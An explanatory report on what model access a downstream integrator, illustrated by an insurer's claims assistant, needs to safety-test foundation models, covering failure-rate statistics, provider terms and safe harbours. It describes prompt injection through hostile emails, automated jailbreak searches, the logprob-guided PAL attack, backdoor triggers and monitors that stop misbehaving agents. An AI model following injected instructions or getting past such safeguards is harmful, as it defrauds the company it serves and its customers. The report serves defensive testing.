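# What model access downstream integrators need to safety-test foundation models they did not train

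## Integrators, providers and the kinds of model access

A foundation model is a large AI model that one company trains on a broad range of text and other data, and that many other companies use for different purposes. Most of those companies cannot afford to train one, so they rent access to an existing model and write their own software around it, such as a bank's chatbot, a law firm's drafting tool, or an assistant that handles insurance claims. An *integrator* is a company that builds another company's foundation model into its own product (the EU AI Act says "downstream provider"). The *provider* is the company that trained the model and supplies it.

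An integrator's customers hold it responsible for how its product behaves, yet much of that behaviour comes from a model that the integrator did not train and usually cannot inspect. The integrator can test the product as often as it likes, but what those tests can establish depends on how much of the model the provider lets it see.

Many businesses now build on foundation models they did not train. The European insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already use generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage, and that they rely heavily on outside suppliers. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance*, reports that insurers prefer to develop their own applications for core processes on top of third-party or open-source models.

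### From the trained model to the customer

Two or three other companies often sit between the provider and the end user. A *cloud host* runs the model on its servers and sells access through an API (application programming interface), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. The integrator builds the product, and a *deployer* uses it in its business. One firm can hold several of these roles. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which supplies both the GPT model and the ChatGPT product, while Microsoft's Copilot runs on OpenAI's model.

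Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Foundry both sell access to models from outside companies. An integrator that buys access there has a contract with the host but, as Schnurr points out, may have none with the company that trained the model. It then has to ask the host about training data or planned updates, and the host may not know the answer.

In the hypothetical example used throughout, an insurer builds a claims assistant on a model it accesses through a cloud host. The assistant reads customers' emails and attachments, looks up the policy, drafts a reply and can order payment for small claims. The insurer is both the integrator and the deployer.

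Real insurers are close to this. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (2026) reports that fully automated processing handled 49.7% of pet-insurance claims in Germany in 2025. In Australia, several software agents work together on claims for spoiled food, 95% of which are for 500 Australian dollars or less. Staff there review potential rejections, which protects honest customers from wrongful refusals but presumably does less to stop fraudsters, who want an approval. Allianz has also announced a partnership with Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models, to build agents for motor and health claims.

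The insurer in the example writes the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. It also decides which documents the software fetches for the model (called *retrieval*), which tools the model may call, what its own filters block, and what the customer and the claims staff see on screen. It does not control the model's weights, the training data, the filters that the provider or host runs around the model, or the timing of updates. Schnurr notes that suppliers may know about upcoming changes and emerging risks that the downstream company does not know about.

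### Faults of the model and faults of the product

If the assistant pays a claim it should have refused, the fault may lie in the model or in the rest of the product. The model might misread dates in a certain format, which it would do in any product. Or the retrieval software might have fetched last year's policy terms, which the model then applied correctly. Many failures require both kinds of fault. For example, a hostile email succeeds because the model follows instructions it finds in a document and the insurer connected the model to a payment tool with no independent check.

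Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*. They define a model as the trained network, a product as an application that uses the model for a particular purpose, and a system as the product together with the monitoring, engineers and users around it. They argue that a safe model can become dangerous once someone connects it to tools such as payment interfaces. They also observe that the right behaviour depends on the product. A brainstorming tool for novelists may need to produce scenes that a mathematics tutor for children must not. The claims assistant is meant to order payments, and only the insurer's rules determine which payments are wrong.

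Testers have tended to examine the model and neglect the rest of the system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes this criticism of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) contrast this focus on the model with older safety engineering, which assesses a self-driving car against the roads and speed limits it will meet. They call the older approach "downstream" safety. Work on large language models is mostly "upstream" and concerns, for example, whether the model could escape human control or explain how to make a bomb.

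Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with few exceptions, safety questions can't be answered without specifying the context of use. Their best example is a phishing email whose text is ordinary because the harm lies in the linked web page, which the model writing the email is not shown. Similarly, a claims assistant may be given a well-forged invoice that contains no sign that the vet never treated the dog. However, their argument is mainly about deliberate misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection, which are most of an integrator's concerns. In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe argues more moderately that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. That seems right for integrators, though they can implement only the system-level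 measures themselves.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how well a safety test of the bare model can substitute for a test of the product. He ran six leading models through four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three kinds of *scaffold*, the code that breaks up a task and passes the pieces to the model, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. Two of the scaffolds changed the pooled safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question among several model calls and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

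The averages hid much larger changes. On one set of questions about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the splitting scaffold lowered the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Question format explains part of this. The splitting step usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the model was in effect answering a different kind of question, and Gringras found that this change alone can shift a score by about 5 to 20 points. The study shows that a provider's published score for the bare model is a poor guide to one particular product, but it does not show that wrapping a model in software makes it less safe. None of the four benchmarks involved anything like a payment tool.

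Testing the product alone is not enough either. The insurer needs to know which component has a fault because that determines who can fix it. It can rewrite its own system prompt within hours. If the fault is in the model's weights, it can report the problem, work around it or change models. A weakness in the model may also appear in every other product built on it, and attackers who learn to exploit it in one product can try the same attack on the others.

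### Inside the model, and attacks on it

A language model works on *tokens*, pieces of text that may be a whole word or a few letters. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token that could come next. Under the standard formula, the probability of token *i* is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens *j*, where *z* is the logit. If only "pay" and "refer" were possible, with logits of 2 and 1, the probability of "pay" would be about 0.73. Its *log-probability* (logprob) is the natural logarithm of that number, about −0.31. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Someone who sees only the finished text cannot tell from one answer whether the probability of "pay" was 0.73 or 0.99.

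The *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that then stay the same for every user and input. *Activations* are the intermediate results the model computes from those weights while processing a particular input. A *gradient* is the direction and rate at which a chosen score changes as the inputs or weights change, and computing it requires the weights.

Two kinds of attack come up repeatedly. A *jailbreak* is a user's input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. In *prompt injection*, somebody hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them against the interests of the person or company using it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a CV containing a hidden instruction for a recruitment system to approve the candidate for interview.

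No defence fully prevents prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists the defences that researchers are trying: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritise instructions over anything in the data, and marking for the model which part is data. All of them impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. The NCSC advises treating the model as a "confusable deputy", an assistant that an outsider can persuade to misuse its powers. The insurer therefore needs some protection outside the model. For example, the payment software itself can refuse any sum above a fixed limit that no wording in an email can raise.

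Testers summarise such attacks with the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that succeed. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents over several turns of conversation, averaged the verdicts of four language models on each attempt. Five of the tested models had attack success rates of around 50%. The rate depends on the attacks tried and the judges used. Interpreting it also requires knowing how many attempts an attacker can make. If each hostile email has a 1% chance of triggering a payment, and the attempts are independent, a hundred emails give a 63% chance of at least one success.

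### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for kinds of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to AI, adds a category for information about the model, and argues for deeper access. The terms apply to the claims assistant as follows.

| Kind of access | What the insurer gets | What it could do with it |
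|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Send test emails; read the replies and payment orders |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internals or controls, such as log-probabilities, filter scores or fine-tuning through an API | See how close the model came to ordering a payment that it did not order |
| White-box | Full access to weights, activations and gradients | Compute which changes to an email push the model towards payment |
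| Outside-the-box information | Facts about training, testing and deployment | Learn whether the provider tested the model against hostile emails, and how |

Information is separate from the scale formed by the other three kinds of access. An integrator can have detailed documents but only black-box access, or hold the weights of a freely downloadable model and know almost nothing about its training data. Documents also vary in depth, from a short public summary to complete records of training and testing.

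The borders between the levels are less settled than the table suggests, especially for *fine-tuning*, which means changing a finished model's weights by training it further on new examples. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box, and only fine-tuning with one's own loss function (the formula that defines what training rewards and penalises) as white-box. This report counts fine-tuning through an API as grey-box, because the customer supplies examples and gets back a changed model without seeing its weights. Casper and colleagues also describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which an outsider may run any computation on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

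Charnock and colleagues also divide access to safety filters among the levels. They put the ability to switch the filters off under black-box access, seeing the filters' responses under grey-box, and testing the filters separately from the model under white-box. They were considering outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities, who may get special arrangements before a model's release. An insurer with an ordinary commercial account generally tests the model and the provider's filters together. When a hostile email fails, the insurer may not be able to tell whether the model ignored the instruction or a filter caught it, and a later change to the filter could let the same email through.

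All these labels describe the insurer's view of the model. It can read its own prompt, retrieval code and payment software line by line.

### What the insurer has to find out

Before the assistant goes live, and for as long as it runs, the insurer has to answer four questions.

1. How often does the assistant err in ordinary use? It may misread an invoice total or cite the wrong clause of a policy. The answer is a rate, and it comes from a large sample of realistic claims.
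2. Can a hostile email trigger a payment? An average over ordinary emails says almost nothing here, because the attacker chooses the wording and needs only one that works.
3. Does the model have hidden faults? A model can behave well on every test the insurer thinks of and still contain, for instance, a *backdoor*: a phrase, planted through the training data, that switches on some other behaviour.
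4. Do last month's test results still hold? The provider may have updated the model and the host may have altered a filter. The insurer's own documents also change, sometimes daily, and any of these can alter what the assistant does with an email it handled correctly in the last round of tests.

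## Testing with text output only

The insurer sees more than the model's replies even with black-box access, because its own logs record the documents its software retrieved, the tool the model called and the amount it tried to pay. This is usually enough to measure how often the assistant errs in ordinary use, and access to the weights would add little. Black-box testing is much weaker against an attacker, and weaker still at finding hidden faults.

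### Running the test

Microsoft recommends that its customers first probe the product to learn what can go wrong, then measure how often those failures occur on a set of test cases, and measure again after changing prompts or filters.

The insurer starts by choosing scenarios. Past claims with known outcomes are the best source, since they contain the blurred photographs and missing pages that invented claims tend to lack. To estimate a rate across all claims, testers sample each kind in proportion to how often it arrives. They can add more cases of rare kinds, such as claims in two currencies, and score those separately.

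The insurer can also draw test scenarios from the provider's rules. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a qualified person must review the outcome of an insurance claim before it takes effect, unless the outcome is wholly favourable to the customer. A reduced payment does not count as favourable, so the insurer can send in claims that deserve partial payment and check that each one reaches a member of staff.

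Next, testers run a copy of the whole product connected to a dummy payment system. The copy needs the same system prompt, retrieval software, filters and settings as the live version, and each trial should start from a clean state. The same email may produce a payment on one run and a referral on the next, because the software normally picks tokens partly at random. Some models let customers reduce that randomness with a setting called *temperature*. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support custom temperature values, so testers have to run important cases several times.

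Testers then grade the results. A short program can compare each payment order with the correct amount. Checking whether a letter explains the policy correctly requires reading it, so testers often use another language model and have staff check a sample. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of good replies produces about 3,000 false alarms in 300,000 trials, and someone has to read them. Where possible, it is better to grade the action than the text, because an assistant can write that it has referred a claim to a colleague and still order the payment.

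Asking the assistant why it paid is a poor way to find the cause. Casper and colleagues warn that explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable.

### From test results to a failure rate

Suppose the insurer runs 1,000 trials and sees no wrong payments. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If every trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

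(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With 1,000 trials the bound is about 0.3%. At that rate an assistant handling 100,000 claims a year would make 300 wrong payments.

| Independent trials | Wrong payments seen | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
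| 1,000 | 1 | 0.47% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

If one trial fails, showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 474,000 trials instead of about 300,000. An imperfect grader also raises the number of trials needed. If the grader misses one wrong payment in ten, the insurer has to divide the upper bound on the failure rate by 0.9, so 1,000 trials with no detected failures support a bound of 0.33% instead of 0.3%.

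The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If staff write 100 claims and have a model reword each one ten times, they get 1,000 emails, but an assistant that misreads one version of a claim will probably misread the others. In the worst case, the sample is equivalent to only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3%. After the insurer rewrites its prompt to fix the failures it found, it needs new claims for the next measurement because it designed the fix around the old ones.

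### When an attacker writes the email

The bound applies only to emails drawn at random from the same source as the test emails, not to wording that a fraudster chooses. One possible wording in ten million might trigger a wrong payment. Ordinary customers will almost never write it, so the measured failure rate can be very low, but an attacker who finds it can use it every day. The tester therefore has to search for bad inputs as an attacker would.

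*Automated red-teaming* uses a second language model to write the attempts. The product responds to each one, and a grader scores how close the response came to the attacker's goal. The second model reads the response and score, then revises its attempt until it succeeds or the budget runs out. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop of this kind that often found a working jailbreak within twenty queries. Zhang and colleagues, discussed again under proxy models, also used text answers to guide a search. The method struggles when every early attempt fails in the same way, because identical refusals don't show which attempt came closest.

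*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is a common template for testing agents that use tools. It simulates an office, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank. The tester gives the agent an ordinary job, such as paying a bill, and hides a hostile instruction in something the agent has to read while doing it. Code then checks the simulated bank account to see whether the agent did the user's job, the attacker's, or both. The original version had 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests.

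AgentDojo measures the attack success rate and how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. Both are needed because an agent that ignored all email would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. The best agents of 2024 completed fewer than 66% of the tasks when not under attack, and attacks on them succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. An insurer could build the same kind of test around its dummy payment system.

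Testing an agent against only a fixed set of attacks can make it look much safer than it is. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US AI Safety Institute described AgentDojo tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A red team from the institute's British counterpart later developed new attacks for that model, the strongest of which succeeded 81% of the time. On a selection of tasks, trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

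In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a public competition to attack 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 of them (about 3%) made an agent break its rules, for example by taking an illicit financial action. When the researchers ran a selection of the strongest attacks against 19 models, nearly all the agents broke their rules for most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 queries. Larger or more capable models were not consistently more robust.

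Providers have since replaced most of those models, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. The difference between stock and tailored attacks is more likely to persist, since it reflects how hard the tester tried. An insurer that finds no working attack can report its methods and number of attempts, but it cannot calculate from them a failure rate for attacks it did not try.

### What the outputs do not reveal

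Some faults occur only with a rare combination of inputs, such as a claim dated 29 February on a policy transferred from another insurer. If one claim in a million has the combination that triggers the fault, 300,000 random trials have about a 74% chance of missing it. Writing targeted test cases helps only if testers already suspect the combination.

A planted backdoor is harder to find. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^16 possibilities. Automated red-teaming improves on near misses, but a backdoor may not produce any, because three correct words out of four may have no effect.

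The choice of tests also introduces bias. Casper and colleagues note that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and that developers who know the tests can correct the tested cases without fixing the flaw. An insurer that swaps customers' names and finds equal payments has useful evidence about how the assistant treats names, but has not ruled out that it uses postcodes as a substitute for names.

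Because the insurer generally tests the model and the provider's filters together, a filter can also hide a weakness in the model. Suppose one model follows the instructions in 20% of hostile emails, but a filter stops 95% of those attacks. Another model follows the instructions in 1% and has no filter. Attacks on either product succeed 1% of the time. If attackers learn to get past the filter, the first product's rate rises to 20%.

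The insurer should test the filtered product, because that is what it ships and what customers and fraudsters encounter. Charnock and colleagues worry that filters hide what a model is capable of, which matters a great deal to someone assessing whether it could help build a weapon but much less to an insurer that pays vets' bills.

The reply is correct about how the product performs today, but that performance could change if the filter changes, and the insurer still has to find out which component stopped an attack. Since June 2026 OpenAI has offered a dashboard of blocked requests, organised by an identifier that customers attach to each end user. An insurer could give test users their own identifiers to separate the trials OpenAI blocked from the others, but it still could not learn how the model would have responded to the blocked ones.

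### Hidden reasoning, cost and interruptions

Many current models work through a problem in text before they answer. Charnock and colleagues say that reading this reasoning can help evaluators distinguish a refusal or an apparently weak performance from a real lack of ability. The reasoning might show the insurer whether the assistant recognised a hostile instruction or overlooked it. But text-only access does not necessarily include the reasoning, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid attempts to extract "protected reasoning" by getting around safeguards.

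Model fees are a smaller obstacle than one might expect for so many trials. OpenAI's standard rates for GPT-6.1 Sol are $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If a claim takes 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, a trial costs 1.5 cents and 300,000 trials cost $4,500. On the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the same trials would cost $225. An agent that makes five such calls per claim would cost five times as much, and grading adds more. But the insurer also needs 300,000 different, realistic claims with known correct answers, and preparing them could easily cost more than running the trials.

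Testing can also be slow. At 100 claims a minute, 300,000 trials take 50 hours, and the provider's rate limits constrain most accounts. Charnock and colleagues warn that these limits may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. OpenAI sets monthly usage limits by tier, moves customers up a tier as they buy more credit, and returns an error when traffic increases too quickly. Testers need to rerun trials that end in such an error. If their software records "no payment" as a pass, it will count these trials as passes and make the assistant look safer.

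Provider monitoring creates a similar difficulty. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced checks that look for signs of misalignment while an agent works and can trigger an alert or stop the conversation for review. A test designed to make an agent misbehave may well set them off. If the insurer discards the stopped conversations, it probably loses some of its worst cases. If it counts them as safe, it may be wrong, because the checks run alongside the agent's work and the agent could order a payment before being stopped. The sensible course is to report stopped trials separately and record whether the agent had already ordered a payment.

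### What provider and cloud terms allow

Providers expect customers to test models but restrict how they do it. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating whether outputs are accurate and suitable for the customer's purpose. It also prohibits bypassing safety mitigations or rate limits. OpenAI may suspend a customer that breaks these rules, without notice if necessary. A breach also removes the customer's protection against claims for indirect damages.

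OpenAI's usage policies that took effect on 20 November 2026 do not make clear which safety tests customers may run. They permit "model evaluation and benchmarking" but ban "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing", without defining the latter. Running a thousand past claims through the assistant looks like permitted evaluation, but an automated search for emails that defeat the model's defences is harder to classify. OpenAI can approve exceptions case by case, and customers can appeal against penalties.

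Anthropic's policy is more explicit. It prohibits users from intentionally bypassing its guardrails without prior authorisation, and gives jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. The policy also covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud host. It allows customers to security-test systems they own, but that exception belongs to the rules on breaking into computers and networks. The insurer could argue that a payment into a dummy account harms nobody, but asking first would be safer because the policy specifically mentions prompt injection. Anthropic may throttle, suspend or terminate access when it suspects a violation, although it says that triggering one of its automatic blocks does not in itself indicate one.

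Cloud hosts may be more encouraging about testing. Microsoft tells customers of its Foundry service to run their own safety evaluations, both on models it sells directly and on models from other companies. Its tools include tests for vulnerability to "indirect jailbreaks", Microsoft's term for prompt injection. An insurer using Claude through a host could therefore have the host's recommendation to run a test but not Anthropic's authorisation. Written consent from both companies, naming the accounts, dates and methods, would resolve this.

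The attacking model in automated red-teaming usually has a provider too, which may not want it used to write attacks. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the Disclose.io project, examines ten US state bills on frontier AI, four of them now law. None contains a safe harbour for authorised security work that uses such a model. The article infers that developers with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks have one more reason to refuse ambiguous requests. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives defenders access to specialised models for authorised red-teaming, but they must apply and be approved.

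### Proposals for a safe harbour

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies for two, one legal and one technical. A company that made the legal promise would not sue good-faith researchers under its terms of service or under US laws against hacking and circumventing copyright protection. The technical promise would commit it to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, review access requests independently, and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from informal discussions among people who chose to do such research, which leaves out anyone the rules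 deterred.

Longpre and colleagues propose that protection should depend on conduct, judged afterwards, so that criminals could not gain it by calling themselves researchers. A researcher would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days. They also insist that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith. They want governments to address criminal liability through guidance or legislation, because no company can offer immunity from criminal law. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) adds that the US Congress encourages protections for security research but has not done the same for AI safety research.

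Companies have been slow to protect outside researchers. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. HackerOne (2026), whose platform companies use to invite outsiders to report flaws, has since launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research that covers safety bypasses and unintended outputs. HackerOne also says that a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI and Anthropic have generally controlled outside testing more tightly. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network, some of whom may contribute as little as five to ten hours a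 year.

These proposals only partly fit an integrator's situation. Longpre and colleagues had public-interest research in mind, while an insurer testing its own product before launch is doing something more like quality control. The insurer could invite researchers to attack its claims assistant and adopt HackerOne's safe harbour to cover them. That would commit the insurer not to sue them, but every hostile email they sent would also reach the provider's model, and the insurer cannot waive the provider's terms.

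## Testing with log-probabilities, filter scores and fine-tuning

If the assistant refers a suspicious claim to staff in all 1,000 test runs, it might still pay that claim once in 2,000 runs or once in 2 billion, and the logs would look the same in either case. A tester with access to log-probabilities can distinguish the two cases, and can also see which of a hundred failed attacks came closest to working. Leading providers have largely stopped supplying log-probabilities for their newest models, so an integrator needs to know what it loses without them.

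### What one query can show

Suppose the assistant must write a one-word decision, "refer" or "pay", at a fixed place in its output. For a claim that staff ought to examine, the model gives "refer" a logit of 9.21 and "pay" a logit of 0. The formula given earlier, known as *softmax*, gives "pay" a probability of e^0 / (e^0 + e^9.21), or about 1 in 10,000. Its logprob is −9.21. Adding the same number to both logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the logits.

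A single request that returns logprobs for both words reveals this 1-in-10,000 chance, even though the assistant almost certainly answers "refer". Without logprobs, the insurer has to run the claim many times and count the wrong payments. When the true probability *p* is small, the standard error of the estimate after *n* runs is about 1/√(*np*) of the true value. Reducing that to 10% requires about 100 wrong payments (*np* = 100), which takes a million runs.

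| Probability of "pay" | Logprob | Runs for a standard error of 10% | Model fees at 1.5 cents a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −4.61 | about 10,000 | $150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −9.21 | about 1 million | $15,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | −13.82 | about 100 million | $1.5 million |

These are the costs of testing one claim, and the insurer has thousands of different ones to test.

Logprobs also make ordinary accuracy scores less noisy. If the model gives the correct policy clause a probability of 0.6, the tester can record 0.6 instead of the 0 or 1 from a single run. Charnock and colleagues cite this as a reason to give outside evaluators access to logprobs.

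### From a token to a payment

The one-word decision is close to an ideal case for testing with log-probabilities. In a real product, several things come between a token's log-probability and the risk of a wrong payment.

APIs that return logprobs usually list only the few most likely tokens. If "pay" ranks ninth, behind "Refer", "escalate" and other variants, a top-five list omits it. The list still gives an upper bound, since "pay" cannot be more likely than the token in fifth place. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) recovers the missing number with a *logit bias*, a setting that lets customers add a constant to a chosen token's logit. Adding 10 to the logit of "pay" multiplies its odds by e^10, or about 22,000, which turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into about 2.2 to 1. "Pay" then appears in the list, and the tester divides its new odds by 22,000 to recover the original odds. The method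 takes two queries, one with the bias and one without.

A payment order also contains an amount, a claim number and an account, so it spans many tokens. The probability of the whole order is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the order's logprob is the sum of the tokens' logprobs. If the four tokens of a short order have logprobs of −9.21, −0.05, −0.02 and −0.10, the total is −9.38, which is a probability of about 1 in 12,000. But the model did not write this order in the test, so the API has to score text that the tester supplies. Some APIs once did this through an "echo" feature, but according to Sitawarin and colleagues, almost no commercial APIs still did by early 2024.

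Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the probability of one sentence does not count other sentences with the same meaning. A letter can approve a claim in hundreds of ways, so the probability of any one wording is only a lower bound on the probability of approval. A call to the payment tool is much better suited to this kind of measurement because its name and format are fixed.

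A single logprob from a reasoning model can be badly misleading, because the probability of "pay" depends on the reasoning sampled before it. Suppose that in 999 runs out of 1,000 the model detects a hostile instruction in its reasoning, and the chance of payment is then one in a million. In the remaining run it misses the instruction, and the chance is 90%. The overall risk is about 9 in 10,000, roughly 900 times what a typical query would show. The insurer has to sample the reasoning many times to find the bad case, which removes most of the advantage of using logprobs.

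Sampling settings also affect how often a model makes a rare decision. The sampler divides every logit by the temperature before the softmax. With only two possible tokens, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of "pay" becomes about 1 in 100 million. A temperature of 2 takes the square root and makes it about 1 in 100. A tester can therefore raise the temperature to bring out rare decisions and then convert the result back, although a high temperature tends to produce nonsense over a long answer. Another setting, *top_p*, discards unlikely tokens. At a top_p of 0.98, a model that gives "refer" a probability of 0.9999 can never choose "pay". Testers therefore need to know whether the reported logprobs describe the model before or after these adjustments.

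### Forecasting rare failures

Jones and colleagues used logprobs to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. For each test query, they calculated the probability that the model would produce a specified bad output. They found that the highest of these probabilities, *p*, rises with the number of queries, and that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks −ln *p* by a roughly constant factor. They fitted this relationship to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extrapolated it to larger numbers of queries.

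The insurer could apply it to emails. Suppose the riskiest of 100 test emails has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of triggering a wrong payment, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1-in-100,000 chance. The values of −ln *p* are 13.8 and 11.5, a ratio of 5/6. Multiplying 11.5 by that ratio twice predicts that the riskiest of 100,000 emails has about a 1-in-3,000 chance. Running 1,000 trials without a failure would have given the insurer only the 0.3% upper bound calculated earlier, and would not have shown which emails were dangerous.

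When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. In a test closer to an integrator's situation, they generated 100,000 system prompts that gave a Claude model different jobs and personalities, and measured how likely it was to choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to two-option questions. Their forecasts of that probability under the worst system prompt were off by 0.05 on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that results from invented multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to behavior in open-ended work.

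The forecasts, like the upper bound on the failure rate, assume that future queries resemble the test queries, so they suit the insurer's question about ordinary errors better than its question about attacks. The method also takes much more computation when many wordings count as the same failure. For that case, Jones and colleagues returned to repeated sampling, collecting at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested Claude models, whose public API does not return logprobs.

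*Importance sampling* reduces the number of samples needed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

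To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered each model's activations to make an unsafe version and sampled answers from it. To correct for the change, they weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each is 1,000 times likelier under it than under the original. A sample of 500 answers then contains about 50 harmful ones, each weighted 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

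Angell and colleagues needed the weights because they made the unsafe version of the model by steering its activations. They mention prompting as another way to make one, and in that case an API that returned log-probabilities for text the customer supplied would be enough in principle. An ordinary API customer who sees log-probabilities only for the tokens the model generates cannot make the correction.

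### Logprobs as a guide for attackers

Automated red-teaming is difficult when every attempt gets the same refusal. Logprobs remove much of this difficulty by showing which attempts came closer to succeeding. If a hostile email raises the probability of a call to the payment tool from one in a million to one in 10,000, the assistant still refers the claim to staff, but the tester knows that the email's wording is worth developing.

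PAL, the 2024 attack by Sitawarin and colleagues, used this idea for jailbreaks. It adds a string of tokens to a forbidden request to raise the probability that the model starts its reply with a compliant phrase such as "Sure, here is". In each round, an open proxy model helps propose and filter 128 variants of the string (a later section covers proxy models). PAL sends the best 32 to the target model and keeps the one with the best score. To save queries, it drops a variant as soon as its reply departs from the phrase if another variant's reply still matches.

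Sitawarin and colleagues tried 50 harmful requests, with up to 25,000 queries for each, and compared PAL with TAP, an automated red-teaming method that uses only the target's text answers. On the open-weight Llama 2 7B, PAL succeeded on 48% of the requests and TAP on 4%. On the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 74% and 58%. On the June 2023 version they were 84% and 80%, a very small difference, especially since the TAP figure came from an earlier paper that scored results slightly differently. PAL was cheaper on all three models, averaging 88 cents per successful jailbreak on the November version.

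A simpler variant without the open model changed tokens at random and kept whatever scored best. It reached a 26% success rate on Llama 2, so the score alone is a useful but imprecise guide. Only 6 of the 37 successful jailbreaks on the November version repeated the target phrase word for word. An insurer could choose a better target, such as the name of its payment tool.

These models are old, but TAP's 4% success rate on Llama 2 is another example of a weak attack making a model look safer than it is. Testers without logprobs can still score near misses from the text of the answers, as the section on proxy models discusses.

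### Why providers withhold them

The same information helps attackers. Removing logprobs and logit bias from an API would be a simple defence against PAL, but Sitawarin and colleagues point out that it makes the API less useful and does nothing against text-based attacks such as TAP.

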